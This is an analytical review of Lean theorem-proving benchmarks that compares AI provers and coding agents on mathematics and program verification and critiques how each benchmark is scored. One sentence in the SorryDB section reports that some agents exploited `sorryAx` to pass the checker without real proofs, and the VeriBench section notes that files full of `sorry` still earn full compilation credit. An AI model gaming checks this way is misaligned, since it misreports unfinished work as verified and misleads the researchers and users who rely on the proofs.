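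In an early snapshot of Lean's leaderboard, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first with 45 solved problems, including Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which many mathematics students learn. By late November 2026, Axiom Prover led with 264, all submitted between August 29 and October 15. An entry called "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol" was second with 262.

Both leaders have solved problems far above the level of a textbook exercise:

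- **The three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture**, proved by Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl. If a set in space contains a unit line segment in every direction, it must have dimension three, even though its volume can be zero.
- **Pardon's theorem of 2013.** The p-adic integers, a number system built from remainders modulo powers of a prime, cannot act as continuous symmetries of a connected three-dimensional manifold without some of them doing nothing.

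The board also has much easier problems, such as Ramsey's theorem for finite graphs, and each problem is worth one point. The largest count at the top of the board, which is probably the number of problems, rose from 112 in the early snapshot to 304. If that is what it counts, the leader's share of the problems rose from 40% to 87%, even though many of the added theorems were harder. Maintainers extend the list instead of replacing it, so a score can only be interpreted alongside its date.

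The second-placed entry shows that general models can compete with a specialised prover at this level. Its name is misleading because it refers to a team, Humanfia, that now mostly uses other models. For Pardon's theorem, the team used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. An orchestrating program splits the theorem into smaller claims, agents prove them in parallel, and the official checker tests every step. The two leaders are two points apart, which is too small a gap on a list of this length to show which is better.

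### What the ranking measures

An open leaderboard records the best results that people chose to submit. Entrants have no common budget and no limit on attempts, and they don't have to report failures. One team could spend a thousand times as much as another on the same theorem, and both would get one point. A system may also score low only because nobody tried it on many problems.

Human help isn't limited either. Humanfia is unusually open about this in its notes on Lean's board. The models wrote the entire proof of the Kakeya theorem, but people gave them a "seed package" with notes on the route to follow, an informal version of the mathematics in the cited papers, and a few Lean lemmas. For a theorem about knots, the package contained the team's earlier partial work. Axiom Prover's entries generally have no such notes, so a reader can't tell how much help it had.

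Entrants can also build on other people's proofs, because the rules let solutions import code from Lean Pool, a collection of Lean projects. One of the board's problems, the Hopf problem, is to find a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. Humanfia's solution imports a Lean Pool project called HopfProblem, so much of the work may already have existed. Reusing a library is normal in mathematics, but it means a point doesn't always measure what the entrant's own system can prove.

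Later entrants also benefit from being allowed to import more libraries. The rules now allow code from CFSG, a library on the classification of finite simple groups. If it contains the full classification, a solver could prove some of the board's group theory problems by going through the list of simple groups, while earlier solvers had to find a direct argument.

The choice of problems puts Aristotle, a specialised prover, at a disadvantage. According to Lean's introduction to the benchmark, the maintainer usually dropped a problem if a single query to Aristotle could solve it. Suppose Aristotle and an equally good rival can each solve 60 of 100 candidate problems in one query, and 45 of these are the same. Removing all 60 that Aristotle can solve leaves 40, of which the rival can solve 15 in one query and Aristotle none. Aristotle may solve some of the 40 with more attempts, but its score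 will understate its ability relative to the rival's. The maintainer describes this as a handicap.

The board is therefore good evidence of what provers can achieve with enough effort and expert support, but it is of little help to a mathematician choosing which prover to use.

### Building the missing theory

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a controlled test of similar work, became available in late November. It tests nine general models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced textbooks, lecture notes and surveys. The team chose results that Mathlib does not cover directly but that are close enough to its contents to be feasible. Experts with at least a PhD wrote the Lean statements, and other experts reviewed them. They also corrected a formula in one source that was missing two factors of one half.

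Each model worked alone in a folder containing the Lean statement, its supporting definitions and the relevant part of the book, including the proof. It could edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib, but had no internet access. The limit was $200 per task. Comparator and a second kernel checked the result in a fresh copy of the folder.

Models sometimes used less than 10% of their budget before reporting that they could not solve a task. When this happened, the harness told them to keep working. The table shows the final scores, the scores without this rule, and each model's relative cost. Relative cost is the median ratio of a model's cost on a task to the lowest cost any model had on that task, taken over the 129 tasks that every model solved.

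| Model | Solved, of 341 | Solved without the rule | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 269 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 211 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 184 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 141 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 138 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 162 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 146 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 9.7 |

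GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead. It solved 281 of the 282 tasks that at least one model solved, including 66 that no other model did. The order of the other models depends partly on the harness. Without the harness rule, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would fall from fifth place to eighth, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from sixth to last.

Even with the rule, 1,327 of the 1,369 failed runs ended because the model gave up, and only 42 because it ran out of money. A harness that made the models keep trying for longer might have raised some scores further. Chance probably had little effect. When the researchers ran two of the models three times on 72 tasks, each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them.

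Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the ability to build missing theory. Of GPT-6 Astra's 281 accepted solutions, 93% used helper lemmas and 73% introduced new definitions. Excluding unused code, the median solution had 300 lines and the longest had 2,640. Only 6% of all these lines belonged to the proofs of the required theorems, and the rest was supporting material. The longer Astra's solution to a task, the fewer models tended to solve it (correlation −0.84).

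This evidence fits the conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a harder mathematical argument would also make the proof longer and cause more models to fail. The paper has a similar weakness in another comparison, where the models solved an average of 66% of tasks with one required proof and 33% of tasks with several. A task counts as solved only if every part is complete, and the median task with several parts has five. A model with an independent 80% chance of completing each part would complete all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even if no part needed new theory.

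Some subjects are much harder than others for all the models. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 on elliptic curves. The gap could reflect how much of each subject Mathlib lacks, or how hard the arguments are. The paper plays down the role of the mathematical field, which is right only in the sense that the models have similar strengths and weaknesses, so none stands out as a specialist in one subject.

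Being able to run Lean mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. With the full set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of the 230 tasks that required a single proof, but it solved only six when it had to write its answer in one attempt without tools. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the researchers' own loop. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code and 13 only in the loop, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

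AutoformBench included no specialised provers, so it can't show whether specialised training helps a system build theory. But the tasks are public, so an independent tester could run AlephProver or Axiom Prover on them under the same budget.

### How much does guidance help?

A more direct way to test the importance of missing theory is to give the prover some of it and see whether it solves more. Cao, Qiu and colleagues, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, designed a benchmark that does this. It has 110 theorems, mostly drawn from Wikipedia, and the researchers plan to add 20 every six months. They tested three models on 20 of the theorems, with three levels of guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved these results:

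| Guidance added to the Lean statement | Theorems solved, of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| A detailed proof in English | 14 |
| Intermediate lemmas stated in Lean, without their proofs | 14 |

The model produced results faster and at a lower cost with the lemmas in Lean than with the English proof, probably because it didn't have to translate them. With only 20 theorems, the size of the improvement is uncertain. A gain of six is statistically significant only if the model lost none of the theorems it had solved without guidance.

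With guidance, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude at a lower cost but took much longer to run. Without guidance, it kept working and eventually solved more than 14 theorems. Cao and colleagues see Claude's low unguided score as a limit of autonomous search, but DeepSeek's result suggests that much of the problem was Claude stopping too early. The third model, Mistral's Leanstral, solved very few theorems in any mode, although it filled some smaller gaps.

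In AutoformBench, giving models a textbook's English proofs made almost no difference to how many tasks they solved. At reduced reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. Some runs clearly benefited from the book, including one that followed its proof of Rouché's theorem on counting zeros. But on another task, Opus left out a necessary condition when it followed the book's argument, and solved the task only in the run without the book.

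The two results are compatible. Frontier models probably know many standard textbook proofs already, so supplying one adds little. The proofs in the Triathlon were also written to be formalised. When an agent failed to formalise a theorem because the text was unclear, Cao and colleagues split the argument into smaller lemmas and tried again. A mathematician should therefore expect a detailed plan, ideally with the lemmas already stated in Lean, to help a prover more than a reference to a book.

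### Gaps in live projects

Lean projects in progress usually contain gaps marked with `sorry`. For *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected 5,663 such gaps from 78 public projects in January 2026. They tested provers on 1,000 of the newest, chosen to cover many projects. More than half came from efforts to formalise a particular theorem or theory, and the rest came from teaching material, libraries, software tools and existing benchmarks.

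A prover must fill one gap, which may be a whole theorem or a single step of a proof. Nobody had published a solution when the researchers took the snapshot, so contamination is less likely than on an old competition problem.

| Method | Prover | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of symbolic tactics | No language model | 8.4% |
| 32 independent attempts | Kimina-Prover, 8 billion parameters | 7.7% |
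| | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 11.3% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 13.2% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 20.5% |
| Up to 16 rounds with Lean's errors | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 27.9% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash with library search | 30.3% |

Kimina-Prover filled fewer gaps in 32 attempts than Lean's ordinary tactics did in one. The specialised models did relatively well only on gaps from existing benchmarks. Letson and colleagues suggest three reasons: the models were trained mainly on competition problems, they learned older versions of Lean, and they were trained to prove whole theorems rather than fill gaps. In the fairest comparison, among provers given 32 attempts without feedback, all three large general models in the table beat both specialised ones. The test doesn't cover the strongest specialised systems, because many had terms of use that ruled out systematic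 testing.

Feedback from Lean again helped more than repetition, and Gemini 3 Flash filled more gaps in 16 rounds with feedback than in 32 independent attempts. Library search helped a little more but could also mislead the model. In a project on Brownian motion, the task was to show that the squared norm of a certain kind of well-behaved random path keeps the path's two defining properties. The version with search relied on a library theorem that did not exist. The version without search read the project's definition and proved both properties directly, as in the toy example above.

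The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because all the provers together filled 35.7% of the gaps, and nobody knows how many of the rest are provable. The checker also rejected solutions that added separate lemmas or imports, which a person working on the project could use. Some agents exploited `sorryAx`, and the researchers removed these cases with a custom script instead of Comparator.

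Future snapshots could develop the same bias that lean-eval has against Aristotle. Letson and colleagues expect the gaps to become harder as mathematicians use provers to fill the easy ones. But if most mathematicians use the same prover, the remaining gaps will be those it couldn't fill, and it will score worse than an equally good but less popular rival.

Mistral's benchmark, FLTEval, uses larger units of work, based on pull requests (proposed sets of changes) to a public project that is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. The system has to complete all the proofs in a pull request and define any new concepts correctly. Mistral published the results in early 2026 when it announced Leanstral, a model with 120 billion parameters that uses 6 billion of them for each token.

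| Model | Passes | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral | 1 | $18 | 21.9 |
| Leanstral | 2 | $36 | 26.3 |
| Leanstral | 4 | $72 | 29.3 |
| Leanstral | 8 | $145 | 31.0 |
| Leanstral | 16 | $290 | 31.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | $184 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $549 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | $1,650 | 39.6 |

With two passes, Leanstral beat Sonnet for about a fifteenth of the price. Opus had the best score by almost eight points. Each doubling of Leanstral's passes added less than the one before (4.4 points, then 3.0, 1.7 and 0.9), although Mistral describes the improvement as linear. If every further doubling added half as much as the last, Leanstral's score would level off at about 33. Leanstral was therefore good value for the easier changes, but more passes would probably not have made it a substitute for Opus.

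These figures come from Mistral, which developed Leanstral. Mistral ran all the models in its own scaffold and had trained Leanstral to use a common set of Lean tools. The Claude models might have done better in Claude Code. Finished versions of the changes may also have been in some models' training data. Extra passes can be less useful in practice than in the test, because Lean can check which of 16 proofs are valid but not which of 16 definitions expresses the right concept. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the result mainly shows how a small specialised model compared with general agents at the time.

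### Correct but hard to reuse

A proof can pass every check and still be of little use to anyone else. Both of these theorems are correct:

```lean
theorem step1 : (3 + 5) * 2 = 3 * 2 + 5 * 2 := by decide

theorem distrib (a b c : Nat) : (a + b) * c = a * c + b * c :=
  Nat.add_mul a b c
```

If a benchmark problem needs only a single case, a proof of that case earns the same credit as a proof that covers every case, but only the general proof belongs in a library. Libraries also need clear names, consistent definitions, short proofs and files that compile quickly.

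None of these benchmarks grades such qualities. Lean's introduction to lean-eval says that the board does not try to measure whether code is readable or reusable. Arnal and colleagues likewise warn that an accepted proof may not be good enough for Mathlib. One lean-eval problem does test definitions. The solver must define the Jacobian of a curve, an object that encodes much of the curve's geometry, and then prove a property that only the right object has. This rules out a wrong definition, but not one that makes later theorems hard to prove.

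Humanfia's submissions show how unwieldy correct proofs can become. Its proof of Pardon's theorem consists of 5,271 Lean files, which the team merged into 1,083 modules so that the official checker could finish in time. The check took 2 hours and 47 minutes on a machine with four processors. Another proof, about a relative of the Mandelbrot set, originally took up about 470 megabytes when compressed, most of it numerical data for the kernel to check. Humanfia also had to adapt many finished proofs to newer versions of Lean, and somebody would have to keep doing so for as long as the proofs remained in use.

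Proof length also differs between models. On the 129 tasks that all nine models in AutoformBench solved, GPT-6 Astra usually wrote the least code, and Kimi K3's median solution was 2.8 times as long as the shortest one. Length is only a rough guide to quality, since a general lemma can be longer than a special case. But reviewers have to read the code before they accept it, and no benchmark in this group measures how long that takes.

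AutoformBench also keeps its tasks separate, so a model gains nothing from writing a definition that would help with the next theorem. Arnal and colleagues propose testing whether agents can recognise that several results need the same missing theory and build it once. The LiveLeanTriathlon team hopes its work will eventually contribute to Mathlib, where human reviewers would judge the code.

A newer benchmark, Lean Refactor Arena, tests one part of the problem. According to its *Contributing* page, it collects long Lean proofs, preferably ones that are slow to compile, and asks systems to shorten them. Its existing examples run from 55 to 209 lines, and its ranking does not simply count lines. A system that does well could make a correct but clumsy proof easier to maintain, but shortening a finished proof doesn't test whether the system can choose definitions that other people can build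 on.

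## Does the ranking hold for proving programs correct?

Systems that can run Lean as they work do far better than whole-proof models on program proofs, as they do in mathematics. The leaders include both general coding agents and specialised systems. Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks that the best systems have since nearly saturated. On a harder test from November 2026, one general model scored far higher than seven other models. The only specialised model came last, but the test did not include the strongest specialised provers.

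### What a program proof involves

Here is a small function with its specification, still unproved:

```lean
def total : List Nat → Nat → Nat
  | [], acc => acc
  | x :: xs, acc => total xs (acc + x)

theorem total_correct (l : List Nat) : total l 0 = l.sum := by
  sorry
```

The function adds each number in a list to a running total called `acc` and returns the total. The theorem states that when `acc` starts at 0, the function returns the sum of the list, as Lean's library defines it.

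A programmer can see at a glance that this is true, but the obvious proof fails. Induction means proving the claim for the list `x :: xs` (x followed by the shorter list xs) while assuming it for xs. The assumption covers only runs on xs that start from 0. After its first step, however, the function is running on xs with a total of x. The prover has to find a stronger claim that holds at every step, called a loop invariant. In this case, the function always returns the running total plus the sum of the numbers left:

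```lean
theorem total_acc (l : List Nat) : ∀ acc, total l acc = acc + l.sum := by
  induction l with
  | nil => intro acc; simp [total]
  | cons x xs ih => intro acc; simp [total, ih, Nat.add_assoc]

theorem total_correct (l : List Nat) : total l 0 = l.sum := by
  simp [total_acc]
```

Mathlib has no theorem about `total`, so the prover has to invent `total_acc`. Edge cases add more work. In Rust, the same loop would add fixed-size integers, and the sum could overflow. Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean, represents this by making each addition return either a number or a failure. The specification then needs a limit on the sum, and the proof has to show that no step exceeds it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that such proofs can require bounds that don't affect the mathematical answer.

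Proofs get longer quickly as programs grow. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the one number that occurs once in a list where every other number occurs twice. The proof takes six lemmas and more than 130 lines. The first lemma shows only that the program's own filter function finds as many copies of a number as the library's `count` does.

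Li and colleagues suggest three reasons why skill in mathematics may not carry over to proving programs correct. Language models' training data includes many explanations of mathematical proofs but almost none of program proofs. Each program defines its own functions, which no library covers. Program proofs also use different tactics, more often induction and case splits over lists and machine integers than algebra.

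In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) measured some of these differences in proofs that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for translated Rust programs. A typical program needed about 30 theorems. Most were short, with a median of eight to ten tactics in nearly every category, but the longest tenth contained almost half of all the tactics. Judging by their names, most of these long theorems deal with loops, recursion and invariants. Steps that break a goal into cases or parts made up 27.6% of the total, compared with 11.8% in a large Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. About half of the lemmas these proofs cited came from Mathlib or Lean itself, so the library was more useful than the toy example suggests. Li and Wang had deliberately written the specifications in Mathlib's terms.

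### Three tasks in one field

Verified programming involves writing a specification, writing a program and proving that the program meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) uses "verification" for the proof alone and "vericoding" for writing both the program and the proof from a specification. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests vericoding on 77 textbook algorithms. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Python program and leaves everything else to the agent. *VERINA*, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks, can test each step separately or in combination.

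| Benchmark | Specification | Program | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | To write | To write | To write |
| VERINA | Given or to write | Given or to write | To write |
| AlgoVeri | Given | To write | To write |
| AutoSpec | Given | Given | To write |
| VeriBench | To write | To translate from Python | To write |

A model's scores on different steps can differ widely. When VERINA appeared in 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. Researchers often use only one step of a benchmark, so two "CLEVER scores" may be for different tasks.

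### Eight provers on the same proofs

Before their audit of CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues compared eight provers on the proof step alone. Each prover received a program and a specification and had to show that they match. The researchers used 49 CLEVER problems that came with a program, and all 189 from VERINA. The table covers the 32 and 183 problems in which nobody had found a fault:

| Prover | Kind | CLEVER (32) | VERINA, basic (106) | VERINA, advanced (77) | VERINA, all (183) |
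|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | General agent | 32 | 102 | 57 | 159 |
| Claude Code | General agent | 31 | 96 | 40 | 136 |
| Aristotle | Specialised | 28 | 89 | 43 | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover | Specialised, whole-proof | 7 | 31 | 3 | 34 |
| `grind` | Symbolic tactic | 5 | 31 | 2 | 33 |
| LeanHammer | Symbolic | 4 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Aesop | Symbolic | 3 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Canonical | Symbolic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

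Kimina-Prover had the best miniF2F score of any open whole-proof model, according to Sosso and colleagues. On VERINA, it solved one more problem than `grind`, which uses no language model.

Kimina-Prover was tested under less favourable conditions than Claude Code and Numina-Lean-Agent. It had one attempt per problem and never saw Lean's errors, while Claude Code had three attempts, Numina-Lean-Agent had up to three rounds, and both could run Lean as they worked. Extra attempts alone would probably not have helped Kimina-Prover much. Li and colleagues gave it and three other specialised provers 128 attempts at each VERINA problem, and the best of the four solved 24.3%. Feedback might have helped more, since it gave the largest gain in Requena and colleagues' tests on mathematics, but nobody tried Kimina-Prover with feedback here.

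Numina-Lean-Agent's lead of 23 problems over Claude Code is too large to be luck, since it is statistically significant on the paired test however little the two sets of solved problems overlap. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.5 as their main model, so the lead must come from Numina's extra tools, which include help from other language models, or from the agents' different limits on attempts.

The gap between Numina-Lean-Agent and Aristotle is less certain. In Harmonic's own 2025 test, listed in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Aristotle proved 160 of VERINA's 189 problems, 28 more than in this comparison. That difference is slightly larger than Numina-Lean-Agent's lead over Aristotle. The comparison therefore shows that Aristotle and the two general agents were far better than Kimina-Prover and the symbolic tools, but it doesn't establish the order of the top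 three. It also dates from early 2026, and much stronger models than Opus 4.5 have come out since.

Claude Code and Aristotle also found faults in 23 problems, 17 from CLEVER and six from VERINA. Aristotle found them by proving statements false, and Claude Code explained them in its replies. Nine were errors in the logic of the specification, six were bugs in the program, five were missing preconditions, and three were off-by-one or boundary errors. Claude Code then proposed a correction for each. Numina-Lean-Agent proved 20 of the corrected statements, Aristotle 12, and Claude Code 11.

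The remaining 183 VERINA problems may include more faulty ones. Harmonic reported that in its own test Aristotle either proved or disproved 183 of the full 189, which means it disproved 23. Random testing by Li and colleagues also found counterexamples to 23 problems. If Sosso and colleagues used a similar version of the benchmark, about 17 of their "sound" problems were false, and Numina-Lean-Agent's 159 proofs were close to the maximum possible.

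### The case for special training

Li and colleagues make the strongest case for training a model specifically on program proofs. Their model, Goedel-Code-Prover, has only 8 billion parameters, but with 32 runs per problem it proved 68.8% of VERINA, 54.0% of CLEVER and 62.3% of AlgoVeri. The five general models they tested, with 128 attempts each, reached at most 23.6% on CLEVER and less than 20% on the other two. CLEVER and AlgoVeri come without programs for most tasks, so GPT-5.2 wrote the missing ones and the researchers checked them by hand.

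Goedel-Code-Prover works in two stages. It first breaks the theorem into lemmas, always choosing the most complex open goal to split next, and then proves each lemma with the help of Lean's error messages. To judge a proposed split of a goal G, it calculates

S = v · max(1 − d̄ / d(G), 0)

The number d(G) counts the logical and program operators in the goal, and d̄ is a smoothed version of the highest count among the new lemmas. The factor v is 1 if the lemmas are enough to prove G and random testing finds no counterexample to any of them, and 0 otherwise. For the function that finds the single number, the goal has 18 operators. One split produces lemmas with 7 and 8 operators, so its score is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. Random testing matters because a false lemma can make the rest of the proof easy but can't be proved itself. The same score guides training and search.

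The general models had none of this. They wrote whole proofs without feedback, while Goedel-Code-Prover could work on a problem for 30 minutes per run and revise each lemma up to 128 times. Li and colleagues say plainly that the budgets are not matched. Their more useful experiment keeps the two-stage search and changes the models that do the work:

| Splits the theorem | Proves the lemmas | VERINA |
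|---|---|---|
| No split | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| No split | GPT-OSS-120B | 20.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | The same model | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | The same model | 68.8% |

The search added about 35 points to the result for Gemini 3 Flash without special training, although part of that came from GPT-5.2 Pro's help with the splits. Replacing both general models with the trained one added another 14 points, or about 27 problems. That gain is statistically significant even if the two versions solved very different problems. Special training therefore let a small model beat much larger ones in the same search. But the small model's training examples came from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so some of its skill comes from general models. Almost all of the benefit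 of training came from imitating these examples, since reinforcement learning raised the score only from 66.1% to 68.8%.

### Why VERINA scores range from 11% to 100%

With the other published results beside it, Goedel-Code-Prover's advantage over general models disappears:

| System | Lean feedback | Effort per problem | VERINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | No | 128 attempts | 10.6–19.6% |
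| Four specialised provers | One of the four | 128 attempts | 15.9–24.3% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Yes | 1 run | 29.1% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Yes | 32 runs | 68.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | Yes | 3 attempts | 74.3% of 183 |
| Aristotle, in Harmonic's test | Yes | Not stated | 84.7% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Yes | Up to 3 rounds | 86.9% of 183 |
| EasyProver with Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 1 run with many sub-agents | 100% proved or disproved |

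General models are at both the top and the bottom of the table, and the main difference is whether they could run Lean and revise. CLEVER shows the same pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex proved 23.6% in 128 blind attempts. In the later audit, GPT-5.4 had Lean tools and wrote and proved programs for 65% of the reference specifications in a single attempt. The newer model may be better, but one version is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

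*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* describes EasyProver, which runs Claude Fable 5 with no extra training. An agent can start further agents to try a different strategy or prove a lemma. Each new agent has its own copy of the project and returns only its result, so failed attempts don't fill up the first agent's context. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. EasyProver settled all 189 VERINA problems, all 77 from AlgoVeri, and 113 of the 143 CLEVER problems that worked in its version of Lean.

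"Settled" includes disproofs, which is reasonable for a benchmark with false statements, but the settled rate isn't comparable with the share that a system proved. Aristotle's 84.7% on VERINA would be 96.8% under this rule. The EasyProver team also did not run Fable 5 with plain Lean tools, so its results don't show how much the elaborate scaffold contributed. Logical Intelligence also reports 100% on VERINA, so the benchmark can't separate the best general system from the best specialised one.

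### Harder tests with translated Rust

Agents still have plenty of room to improve their scores on AutoSpec. To build the benchmark, Li and Wang collected 159 Rust programs, translated them into Lean with an extended version of Aeneas, and wrote a specification for each by hand. The first tier contains 93 everyday programs, such as sorting and basic graph algorithms, averaging 87 lines of Rust. The second tier contains 66 programs, which average 289 lines and have specifications that often involve a named theorem. Each agent had 100 tool calls per program, except Leanstral, which had 400. Comparator graded the proofs.

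| Model | Agent software | Solved, of 159 | First tier | Second tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 116 | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 30 | 25.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 20 | 17.2% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 17 | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 16 | 16.1% | 1.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 10 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 6 | 6.5% | 0% |
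| Leanstral 1.5 | Mistral Vibe | 4 | 4.3% | 0% |

On AutoSpec, Opus 5.5 solved almost four times as many programs as the runner-up, but on ProofBench it was only one problem ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, a model closely related to that runner-up. AutoSpec is also much harder than earlier tests. Claude Code completed 31 of 32 proofs on CLEVER using Opus 4.5, which solved only six of 159 on AutoSpec.

Leanstral 1.5, the only specialised model tested, came last despite its larger allowance, though it solved only two fewer problems than Opus 4.5. It is a small model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. AutoSpec did not test AlephProver or Aristotle, so it doesn't show how the strongest specialised systems compare with Opus 5.5.

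A limit on tool calls also favours agents that waste few of them. Li and Wang traced the agents' actions and found that GLM 5.3 spent 53% of its calls in phases devoted mostly to reading files, compared with 16% for Opus 5.5. The agents seemed to have memorised much of Mathlib. Opus 5.5 had looked at only 6% of the Mathlib files whose lemmas its proofs cited, but at 63% of the Aeneas files. Several agents used many calls looking for the right lemma in Aeneas, a much less familiar library.

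Li and Wang tested this explanation by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a text guide to the environment. It contained useful lemmas, templates for proofs about loops, a map of the library and advice on using the tool calls, but no solutions. The model then solved 34 of the 142 programs it had failed before, for a total of 51. That would have put it in second place, although the other models had no guide. Nobody reran the failures without the guide, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. Even so, the guide may have supplied much of the knowledge that would otherwise require special training. The model solved none of the 34 graph programs with or without the guide.

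The proofs cover an idealised version of the Rust programs. Li and Wang replace floating-point numbers with exact rational or real numbers, and many machine integers with unlimited ones, so an agent often doesn't have to handle rounding or overflow. AEGIS, a set of tasks from the EasyProver team, keeps fixed-size integers. The team's pipeline writes Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translates them and generates specifications automatically. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements. It proved 66.7% of those about easy problems and 37.6% of those about hard ones. Nobody knows how many of the unproved statements are true, and no other prover has published results on AEGIS, so it can't yet rank systems.

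*Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing both the code and the proofs for 43 programs, each made up of several Lean modules. It reports that the agents struggle with organising work across a repository rather than with proving individual statements.

### Stating the theorem

In all these tests, somebody else provides the specification, but Miranda and colleagues give the agent only a Python program. It has to write a Lean version, tests, theorems about the program's behaviour, and proofs. They score three things from 0 to 1: whether the file compiles, the share of its own theorems that the agent proved, and how closely those theorems match a reference set. The combined score is the cube root of the product of the three, so one very low score pulls down the whole.

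| System | Compiles | Own theorems proved | Match with reference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one reply without tools | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Miranda and colleagues conclude that formulating theorems is "a bottleneck at least as severe as proof search". The match scores are low and barely differ between the two agents and the single reply, so being able to run Lean did not help the agents choose better theorems. The specialised model again came last.

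However, the scores may exaggerate the problem. Another language model, Sonnet 4.6, judged the match, and the researchers did not calibrate it against human ratings. A similar judge agreed only moderately with people (correlation 0.61, rank correlation 0.38). More importantly, the CLEVER audit showed that a valid specification often differs from the reference, so many of the theorems that score poorly on VeriBench could be reasonable. VeriBench's task is harder, though, because its reference files usually contain several theorems per program.

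The share of theorems proved is also hard to compare, because a file that doesn't compile scores zero. The 31% of single replies that compiled must therefore have contained proofs of about 90% of their theorems (0.28 / 0.31). Claude Code made every file compile but proved only 11% of the theorems it stated. Since files with `sorry` still compile, an agent can reach a perfect compilation score with most of its proofs missing. The single replies that compiled may also have come from easier programs or contained less ambitious theorems.

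### The same programs in other languages

Lean requires an explicit proof, but some verification languages do much of the proving automatically. In Dafny, and in Verus, which checks Rust code, the programmer adds hints such as loop invariants and an automated solver tries to prove the rest. For an earlier and much larger vericoding benchmark, Zhao and colleagues cite success rates of over 80% in Dafny and 40% in Verus, while *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* gives 27% for Lean. But the languages had different problems, or specifications of different difficulty, so the gap doesn't show how much the language matters.

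Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote matching specifications for their 77 algorithms in all three languages. The models had to write both the program and the proof, and could revise them in response to errors. The percentages count only programs that also use the requested algorithm, as judged by a language model.

| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
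| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 30.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 18.3% | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 13.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Every model did best in Dafny, but the ranking of the models depends on the language. GPT-OSS-120B was behind Qwen3-235B in Dafny and Verus but ahead of it in Lean. Gemini 3 Flash solved ten more problems than GPT-5.3 Codex in Verus and three fewer in Lean. The Lean difference could easily be luck, and Gemini's lead in Verus may be partly due to its extra rounds. Zhao and colleagues found that the models also failed differently in each language. In Dafny they could usually concentrate on the logic, in Verus they often struggled to write valid syntax, and in Lean they invented tactics and lemmas that don't exist.

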